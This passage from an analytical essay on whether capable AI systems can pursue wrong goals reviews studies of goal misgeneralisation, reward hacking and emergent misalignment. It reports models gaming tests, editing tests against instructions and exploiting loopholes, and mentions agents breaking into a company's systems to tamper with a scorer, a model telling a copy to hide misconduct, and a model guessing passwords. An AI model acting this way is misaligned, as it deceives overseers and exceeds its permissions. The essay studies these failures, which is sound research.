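A more basic problem is that bias in this sense isn't the same as having a wrong goal. RobertM argued this about the small networks, which missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were heading somewhere else. In the table, likewise, Agent A might fail its 15 tests because they are too hard. It might even write different faulty code each time, but the measure would still count those failures as perfectly consistent because it records only whether the code passed. *The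 hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues similarly that variance combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

These tests also might not find a machine that was hiding its goal. RobertM argued that such a machine would behave well while people measured it, so the measurements would pick up only its occasional slips. The second author replied that a deceptive machine would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people didn't want. That is true once the machine acts on its goal, but it has no reason to do so while answering a benchmark of science questions.

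One reader gave a better reason to think the measure has some bearing on the smiley-face argument. A machine with excellent abilities and a wrong goal would usually know the best way to achieve that goal, so it should go wrong in the same way each time. If capable models go wrong differently each time, this is some evidence that they don't combine excellent abilities with a wrong goal. The reader considered it extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems, which seems fair because the tests had little to do with the models' own goals.

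### Skill and goals in a long project

The two views lead to different expectations about an AI that spends years building nanotechnology. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, it is entirely possible for an AI to be superb at chemistry and have an absurd idea of happiness. But an AI with uneven abilities might also lack some other ability the project needs, and so never build its factory. Their view removes one reason to think the smiley-face machine is impossible, but it doesn't make such a machine likely.

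On the hot mess view, a machine would be erratic in both its engineering and its goals. It might start a smiley factory, lose interest and then order the wrong materials for something else. Small deviations would also add up over a long project unless something corrected them. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures more like industrial accidents. They give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. Sohl-Dickstein expects such faults to be obvious at every stage of development, which would support the critics' claim that people would notice a confused machine before it became powerful.

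However, incoherence describes the kind of errors a machine makes, not how many. If developers made errors rare enough, a machine could finish a long project even if its remaining mistakes were completely random.

The paper also makes an exception for faults in the training objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: how far a model departs from the objective it was trained on, and how far that objective departs from what its designers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they worry it would come to dominate, because greater capability reduces the first part and the variance but not the second.

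Suppose the two parts of the bias are 0.1 and 0.3, and the variance is 0.16. The squared bias is also 0.16, so the incoherence is 0.5. If better training removes the first part and cuts the variance to 0.01, the total error falls from 0.32 to 0.10, but nine tenths of the remaining error comes from the faulty objective. A machine rewarded for whatever Hibbard's recogniser counts as a smile would have this kind of fault. As it improved, it would become more consistent both at engineering and at pursuing the wrong goal.

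## Do capable systems misread their goals or disregard them?

Defenders of the smiley-face argument claim that a machine can know what people want and still do something else. Researchers can test this by asking a system that has done the wrong thing what its users wanted. The earliest experiments couldn't include that question because their agents had no language and no knowledge that people had built them. Later experiments could, and the answers have been mixed.

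### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Its best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

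An agent that isn't aiming for the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Even if the whole difference came from aiming for the coin, it would amount to only about 8% of the levels in which the baseline agent missed. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

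In an ordinary level, running to the right looks the same as running to the wall. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's critic, a second trained part that estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. Although training had rewarded only coins, the agent had learned to move right, while its critic had learned to associate the wall with reward.

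The agent might have been malfunctioning rather than pursuing a wrong goal. To tell the difference, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path *τ* that an agent takes. The path has probability *p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) if the agent is pursuing some reward, and *p*<sub>device</sub>(*τ*) if it is following a rule with no aim behind it. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns little of the intended reward and that *p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) is larger than *p*<sub>device</sub>(*τ*). In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that went to its target's former location and about 0.07 for one that got stuck.

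In another of their games, an agent treated a means as an end. It earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When the researchers made keys outnumber chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although it could use only half of them.

The coin-running agent doesn't fit any of the three kinds of misreading. It had no idea what its designers meant, so it could neither misinterpret their wishes nor disregard them. A perceptual error is harder to rule out, because an agent that never needed to look for the coin may not have learned to notice it. But the design didn't prevent agents from learning about coins, since they went for the coin much more reliably when it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can keep its skill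 while pursuing a goal that nobody rewarded. Critics can fairly reply that an agent this ignorant would never design anything.

### Early examples from language models

Shah and colleagues looked for the same fault in language models, which at least receive instructions in words. They gave Gopher, a model from DeepMind, ten sample dialogues in which the computer prompted the user for the values of two unknowns before answering a sum such as *x* + *y* − 3. The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once the values of all the variables were known. Gopher did well on new sums with one or three unknowns. But when the sum was 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had replied.

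This looks most like an interpretive error. The ten dialogues fit both the rule "ask about whatever you don't know" and the rule "ask at least one question first", and Gopher behaved as though it had learned the second. The dialogues don't show whether it could have labeled the question pointless, so they aren't evidence of disregard.

The other example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues call this only a possible case of goal misgeneralisation. The model may have seen mostly innocent questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the subject. But the labellers were told to put helpfulness before harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, the model learned what its labellers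 taught it, and the fault lay in the goal specification.

Shah and colleagues also say that they deliberately designed many of their examples, so these are weak evidence of how common the fault is. They had to invent their example of a system that knows what its user wants but disregards it, which would be a clear motivational mismatch. In this example, an assistant has learned to book restaurant tables for a woman called Alice and her friends. During a pandemic, it knows that she would rather meet by video, but it keeps trying to get her into a restaurant and lies to her about vaccines to persuade her.

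### What o3 said about its own cheating

Real cases soon followed. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, gave them tasks in software development and AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that some models tried to get high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring or subverting the set-up of the task. METR had the most examples from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI has since replaced.

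How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the set of tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a general collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a collection of research engineering tasks, and *Every Model Cheats* (2026) gives the rate there as over 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to exploit and may also have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. METR used different methods to detect cheating in the two collections and thinks it may have missed a good deal of it.

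METR then asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention. In one case, o3 had planned to get a near-perfect result without doing the calculation the task was about, and it answered "no" all ten times METR asked. On some other tasks, it reliably said its conduct was what the user wanted. So the same model seems to have shown a motivational mismatch on some tasks and an interpretive error on others.

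Ten identical answers about one plan show that the answer is stable, but not that o3 would give the same answer about its other plans. The question also came after the plan, so o3 may have failed to apply what it knew while planning. But forgetfulness is a poor explanation for what happened when METR tried several reminders on one task, with 20 runs for each wording. Instructions to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the runs.

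When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR admits the story was contrived, so the model may not have believed that anything was at stake.

People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw. METR's impression was that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models. METR also saw similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its *Progress Report* (2025) mentions many detected cases of cheating by GPT-5.

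### Tests that contradict the instructions

METR's reviewers had to judge case by case whether a clever solution was cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks that came with a written specification and tests, and changed the tests to contradict the specification. In one task, a function had to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed had departed from its instructions.

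The tests were altered in one of two ways. A one-off change replaced a single expected answer with a wrong one. A conflicting change kept the right answer and added a second test that required a different one, so the tests contradicted each other as well as the specification. On tasks based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of those with one-off changes and 54% of those with conflicting changes. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems.

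A reasonable programmer could be confused by the one-off tasks, because real specifications are often out of date and a test that requires 3 may look like a correction. Confusion is a less plausible explanation on the conflicting tasks, because no ordinary program could pass both tests. GPT-5 cheated less often on these, which fits the idea that it was sometimes confused on the one-off tasks, although the two kinds of task may also differ in difficulty. It still cheated on more than half of the conflicting tasks.

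Zhong and colleagues also varied what they told the models and what the models could do.

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5's cheating rate | o3's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From looser instructions to the strictest | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | From 92% to 1% | From over 85% to 33% |
| Adding an option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | From 54% to 9% | From 49% to 12% |

Clearer instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating in the first row, but this may not be strong evidence that the model had been confused. The loosest wording required it both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. The next version dropped the words about passing, and both models still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest version told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to shape the code to pass it. This both clarified what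 the user wanted and gave the models an acceptable alternative to passing.

The second row separates these two effects better. The models already had strict instructions on the SWE-bench tasks, and cheating fell sharply when they were also given the option to report an error in the task and end the run. Many of the earlier violations probably happened because the models had to continue with a task that had no honest solution. The option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, so this explanation may not hold for every model.

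None of this requires a perceptual error, since the models could read the specification and the tests. Some of the ways they passed the tests took considerable programming skill. When the instructions were looser, some of the results were errors of interpretation and others were deliberate departures from the specification, and the rate alone doesn't show how many there were of each.

### Seeing a loophole and using it

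Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested what models understand separately from how they act. In one experiment, a model had objects such as gold rings and was told to keep as many as possible, but it also had to comply with a user who asked for "some" of them. Handing over one ring would technically comply, although anyone who asks for some rings probably wants more than one.

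In a separate multiple-choice question, the researchers asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one. All the larger models answered correctly every time. Yet Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave away just one object in 318 of 480 trials, whether it had 10 objects or 10,000, and whether they were cheap or expensive. Its stated reasoning in one trial was that "some" was ambiguous and that giving the smallest quantity let it keep the most. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also used the loophole, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away more than one object.

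The next experiment used card-game rules whose conditions could be grouped in two ways. A rule might give 10 points for a card that "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter H", and 90 points otherwise. For some cards, the grouping changes the score. Choi and colleagues paired each rule with a version that swapped the points, so a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would gain nothing overall. It could raise its score only by choosing the grouping that gave it more points.

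Larger models tended to score above chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most of the three commercial models tested, though it fell far short of exploiting every opportunity. In one example, it worked out both readings and chose the one worth 90 points. The models usually recognised that the opponent would prefer them to get fewer points, and they followed the rules well when the wording was clear.

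A similar experiment with tax rules gave a less certain result. The larger models often chose the lower tax, but many said that the government would prefer them to pay less. Some gave the reason that high tax rates can reduce revenue. A model that believes this isn't knowingly defying the government, even if its economics are doubtful.

The larger models in the ring experiment probably didn't misinterpret the request, because they interpreted it correctly when asked. Their behaviour looks like a motivational mismatch, but the researchers had supplied the competing goal. A model that keeps its rings is following one instruction at the expense of another, much as an employee might follow company policy when a customer wants something else. The experiment shows that a model can understand a request and not act on it, but not where an unwanted goal would come from if nobody supplied one.

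Choi and colleagues add that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its answer. The multiple-choice question partly avoids this problem because it tests what the model can infer without relying on the model to explain its own behaviour.

### A measurement that depends on the definition

A year after its report on o3, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It could no longer regard cheating as a minor problem, because the estimate depended almost entirely on how it handled the attempts that involved cheating.

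| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The standard rule may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to complete some of the tasks on which it cheated honestly. Counting those attempts as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR thought the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on other test results and the general trend.

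METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallows. Because this definition covers only behavior, the high rate could include some cases in which a model misunderstood the task. METR also says the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate.

Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR provide stronger evidence that the model knew its conduct was unacceptable. In some of them, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. It is hard to see why a model would do that if it thought it had done nothing wrong. According to R&D World, OpenAI has acknowledged that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and invented research results.

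METR found it reassuring that these faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected them. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI's agents showed the same interest in scoring outside the test environment in July 2026, when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the reason agents most often gave for joining the attack was to learn how their test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

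### Disregard, habit or confusion

Reasonable confusion explains some of these cases. It is the obvious explanation when o3 responds that its conduct was what the user wanted. METR also suggests that a model may treat an evaluation as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task is to break into things. Some programs may fail because the model inferred poorly what the specification implies. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger models are better at this inference but still fall short.

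An agent can also appear to cheat when it is only being careless. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. Claude Opus 4.6 took the shortcuts most often, at a rate of 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least often, at 20.8%. Five of the seven agents took them more than half the time. Prompts that stressed the need for valid results didn't reliably reduce the cheating. But one kind of shortcut was near-duplicate data, which an agent might exploit without noticing, as human researchers sometimes do. The rates are therefore weaker evidence of disregard than they first appear.

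Other cases are much harder to explain as confusion. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* includes a data-entry test in which one task is to summarise an article, but the file is empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed that the article was missing, read the scoring program, and invented a summary that would pass. No one could sensibly read the request as asking for a summary of a missing article.

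In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's conduct without changing its understanding. They had each of three models write short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none involving cheating. They subtracted the model's average internal activity for stories where the task went well from its average for stories where it went badly, and called the resulting pattern "task badness". They could then add this pattern to the model's internal activity, or subtract it, while the model worked.

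On one impossible programming task, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B normally cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of the pattern lowered this to 39%. Throughout the moderate range, the model always recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy. On a second task, adding the pattern raised the cheating rate from 41% to 87%. The model gave up on honest attempts sooner and sometimes described itself as going in circles.

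In this experiment, the model's behavior changed a great deal while its understanding of the problem stayed the same, so a failure to notice the contradiction can't explain the cheating. The model could still have misjudged how the user would feel about an edited test, and it often justified its edits by saying that the test contained a typo. This is a weak excuse, because the model had explicit instructions not to modify the tests.

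Subtracting a larger amount of the pattern stopped the cheating altogether, but because the model had developed something like a perceptual error. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even straight after a message that they had failed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly found, in simple grid worlds, that some apparently safe behaviour reflected misunderstanding. A low rate of cheating therefore doesn't prove that a model understands what people want, let alone that it cares.

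Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues got less clear results from other models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was about as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated on the programming problems by using a forbidden source of answers. The model could still state its choice explicitly, as when it wrote in its reasoning, after 23 failures on a hard problem, that it couldn't produce a solution and "might cheat".

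The main alternative to deliberate disregard as an explanation for gaming is learnt habit. During reinforcement learning, models earn reward for passing automatic checks, so any trick that passes them becomes more likely. The study that included the empty file also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others, as we would expect if models pick up habits mainly from coding exercises. But some of the increase reflects the later models' greater ability, because earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it.

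One of METR's observations looks even more like a habit. On a programming-contest task, o3 often assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, although there were none to read. METR suspects that the model had learned this behaviour by cheating in training. A model that was carefully working out how to cheat would presumably have checked first that the answers were there.

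Giving a model more time to think doesn't reliably stop it from gaming its tasks, as it might if gaming were only a reflex. In the comparison of reasoning models, every model gamed its tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the difference was uncertain in half of the cases. But two Claude models gamed their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with a little or a lot. Thinking may help a model find more opportunities to game, or it may just fail to suppress the habit. The chess results that *Every Model Cheats* cites from Palisade Research fit either explanation. When it was losing, o3 hacked the chess program in 88% of runs, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, did so only when someone nudged them.

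Habit and knowledge can also go together. A driver who always goes a little above the speed limit knows the limit but may not think about it on a particular journey. The evidence about o3 fits this combination quite well. Training may have made o3 likely to go for the score, with its knowledge of the user's wishes too weak an influence to prevent it. That would still be a motivational mismatch, and a counterexample to Pinker's idea that an intelligent system could go this wrong only through misunderstanding.

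The cheating doesn't show that these models have high scores as a final goal. A model with that goal should look for shortcuts wherever it has the chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted opportunities to cheat, and found that how often a model cheated in one setting didn't predict how often it cheated in another. Part of this variation is explained by some opportunities being harder to find than others, but the result doesn't support the idea that one steady aim is behind all the cheating.

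The option to stop in ImpossibleBench is better evidence on this point. It cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%. If GPT-5's final goal had been to pass the tests, it would have had no reason to stop without passing them, unless it expected to get credit for stopping. The smiley-face machine would not take a similar option, because stopping would mean fewer smileys.

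## Do goal errors become rarer as ability grows?

The models that cheated on their tests were among the most capable of their time, so ability and wrong goals do occur together, at least in a mild form. The critics could still be right in practice if wrong goals become so rare as machines improve that nobody ever builds a capable machine with one.

### What "correlated" can mean

People often ask whether ability and goal errors are correlated, which can mean three things:

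- Across models, do abler ones make fewer goal errors?
- Within one model, do goal errors and technical errors happen on the same tasks?
- If training causes one kind of error, does it also cause the other?

Goal errors and engineering errors can rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Newer models might make fewer of both simply because their developers spent more on everything. A model might also make both kinds of error on the same difficult tasks, yet keep all its skill after someone deliberately corrupted its goal.

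Even if more capable models clearly had fewer goal errors, that wouldn't settle the argument. Suppose there were 1,000 systems, of which 500 were competent engineers and 200 had a goal error.

| How ability and goal errors are related | Competent systems with a goal error | Other systems with a goal error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Only 2% of competent systems have one | 10 | 190 | −0.45 |
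| No competent system has one | 0 | 200 | −0.50 |

The correlation between ability and goal error can't go below −0.5 here, because most of the incompetent systems have no goal error. Having ten competent machines with wrong goals instead of none therefore changes the correlation by only 0.05, which is far too small a difference to detect by comparing a few dozen models.

The middle row would still partly support the critics. Cutting the number of such machines from 100 to 10 removes 90% of the danger if the danger is proportional to their number, but much less if a single machine could do irreparable damage.

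### Abler agents with a flawed reward

An early experiment kept each faulty goal the same and changed only the agent's ability. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game about flying a plane. The researchers trained each agent on a flawed reward, then scored it on the true one. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

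With five of the nine rewards, larger agents earned less of the true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size, because the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars join, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the motorway, but larger networks stopped them on the slip road.

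Some invented numbers show how keeping a car off the motorway can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays at a standstill, the other 20 travel at 28, and the average over all 21 cars rises to 26.7, even though the waiting driver can't complete the trip.

The researchers also varied ability in other ways. Finer control over the cars left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent a better picture of the epidemic and slightly lowered its true reward. That true reward included the political damage from restrictions, which the agent's reward left out. Larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see much sign of infection, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low.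 Some people would call that good policy, so it counts as a goal error only if one accepts the researchers' measure of success.

The other four rewards are evidence for the critics. In one version of the Atari game, the agent earned reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the researchers counted the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Ability helped here because the flawed goal and the intended one needed the same skills. (Some agents did find a bug that left the plane motionless at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

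In most of the nine cases, the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated, yet agents still gamed the flawed one. A proxy that usually agrees with the intended goal may therefore give little protection against an agent that can find the exceptions. This counts against the idea that better engineers will automatically have better goals. But the researchers added the flaws deliberately and didn't fix them, whereas a designer who saw cars stuck on the slip road would change the reward.

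Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that designers can never remove every flaw. Even with a perfect objective, a trained model falls short of the best possible one for three reasons:

Shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a finite network can't represent every function. Estimation error arises because training data are limited, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best settings. Larger networks, more data and longer training can reduce these errors, though not to zero. None of them corrects an objective that fails to express what the designers wanted. (Hägele and colleagues made the same exception in their study of incoherence.)

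Maier and colleagues then appeal to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. They think that under strong enough optimisation, the result people wanted will probably start to worsen as the proxy improves. They add that nobody can predict the turning point.

Their argument gives good reason to expect that some goal error will remain, but that error could be too small to matter. The argument doesn't establish how many competent systems would have a serious error. The traffic agents are an example of a hidden turning point, but the plane shows that more ability doesn't always lead to one.

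### Which safety tests track ability

Language models allow a broader comparison, since researchers can give many of them the same tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models. It combined each model's results on twelve ability tests into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation. This is some evidence against the view that a machine's abilities are only loosely linked, although all twelve tests used written questions.

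The researchers then measured how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on various safety tests. A score of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed, so the most capable model is the least safe.

| Test | What it measures | Match with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is right in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
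| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

More capable models knew more about ethics, but they didn't behave better in the adventure games, and they flattered users more. This is the difference between an interpretive error and a motivational mismatch. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between moral knowledge and behaviour, but they warn against relying on it without measurement, because other tests of behaviour might correlate closely with ability.

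Sycophancy resembles the smiley-face problem on a small scale, since a model that tells users what they want to hear is pursuing a sign of satisfaction at the expense of the truth. Almost the same trend (−65.6%) appeared in base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into chat assistants, so sycophancy may not be a side effect of training models to please people.

The result can also depend on which part of a test someone reports. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that the accompanying text answers and others where the text is ambiguous. More capable models did better on the first kind, with a correlation of 76.8% between ability and score. On the second kind the correlation was −37.3%, so more capable models did slightly worse, if anything. Ren and colleagues define "safetywashing" as presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety, and complain that developers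 have cited results of the first kind as evidence of safety.

### Errors on the same tasks

Comparing models with each other can't show whether a model's goal errors happen when a task exceeds its ability. Some of the cheating described earlier suggests they do. o3 hacked the chess program when it was losing, and GPT-5 cheated much less on impossible programming tasks when it could stop and report the problem.

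Anthropic's monitoring of its own models fits this pattern. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model) describes occasional attempts by the model to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue an independent goal. In one case, an early version of the model responded to a technical obstacle with a goal error: after being accidentally logged out of a service, it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

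If this pattern is general, greater ability has two opposite effects on goal errors. Suppose a model games half of the tasks that it can't do honestly. If it can't do 40 out of 100 tasks honestly, it games 20. A better model can't do 10 of the same 100 tasks, so it games only 5. But people give better models harder work. If the better model can't do 40 out of 100 harder tasks, it will again game 20. Goal errors would then become rarer on any fixed test, as the critics expect, but not in use.

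The calculation assumes that the better model is no more inclined to look for shortcuts and no better at finding them. To check this, researchers would have to record whether a model can do each task honestly and whether it cheats on that task, because an overall cheating rate combines the two.

### When training damages a model's values

The most direct test of the critics' argument would be to give a capable model bad values and see whether it keeps its skill. Research on emergent misalignment comes close to this. Jan Betley and colleagues introduced the term in a 2025 paper to describe bad behaviour that spreads far beyond the narrow task on which developers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples). For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of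 misalignment that arose from reward hacking, so gaming tests might affect more than a model's test results.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers written as if by a character who was malicious, sycophantic or prone to making things up. The examples came from a narrow subject such as health, careers or car maintenance, but the models showed the same traits on other subjects. Models trained on the malicious character scored almost exactly as well as before on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while models trained on incorrect advice did consistently worse across the test's subjects.

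For the malicious character, the researchers changed a model's conduct without reducing what it knew. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can't have good values or technical knowledge without the other. Training on incorrect advice did damage knowledge, so the effect depends on what the training teaches. However, MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and a model that keeps its score might still do badly on a long engineering project. The models had also acquired their abilities before their conduct changed, as in the GPT-2 accident.

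The insecure-code result is better evidence for the critics, because a technical fault in the training examples leads to bad conduct elsewhere. This fits Railton's suspicion that sensitivity to moral features develops together with sensitivity to other features. But the result shows an effect of bad engineering on conduct, while the smiley-face argument depends on whether a bad goal would harm a machine's engineering.

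Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes it to the erosion of the internal structures that earlier safety training built. The study of characters concludes instead that fine-tuning shifts the model's general disposition. If erosion were the whole explanation, harmless fine-tuning might do some of the same damage.

The usual measure of emergent misalignment doesn't separate bad values from a general loss of ability, so some models that researchers have counted as misaligned may just have become less capable. Its results can also change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) offers a way to tell bad values from lost ability by comparing each harmful fine-tuning with a matched harmless one. It measures how eight kinds of bad behaviour change from the original model to the fine-tuned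 one, and reports ability, coherence and refusals alongside them.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. The misalignment affected some questions more than others, and a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which ones. So even a change that spreads widely doesn't give a model one uniformly bad goal.

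### What developers report about recent models

The studies by Pan, Ren and their colleagues are now dated, and the best public evidence about current models comes mostly from the companies that make them. Anthropic runs an automated audit that scores each model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. The company also rates the risk that misaligned actions by its models will lead to very serious harm. The results below are from the system cards for four models released between June and September 2026.

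| Claude model | Ability | Conduct in tests | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Above Opus 4.8 | Roughly level with Opus 4.8 | Very low |
| Opus 5 | About level with Mythos 5 | Best so far | Very low |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's most capable at the time | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | Equal to or above Mythos 5.1 on many tests | Best so far | Low |

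Behavior improved over the four releases as a whole, as the critics would predict, but it didn't improve each time ability did. Mythos 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 without behaving much better, and Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Opus 5 but behaved slightly worse. Opus 5 behaved better than Mythos 5, although their scores on Anthropic's overall index of ability were indistinguishable.

A small trial described in the Opus 5 card separates good conduct from good engineering even more clearly, because the model with the better audit scores, Opus 5, was the less reliable engineer. Each model had to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project by itself and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are far too few to establish a pattern.

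An overall score also hides cases where some behaviors improve while others get worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse, and less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

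Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to exceed its instructions or do things that are hard to reverse. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared when it worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards. Whether its goal errors have become rarer depends partly on whether helping a malicious user counts as a goal error.

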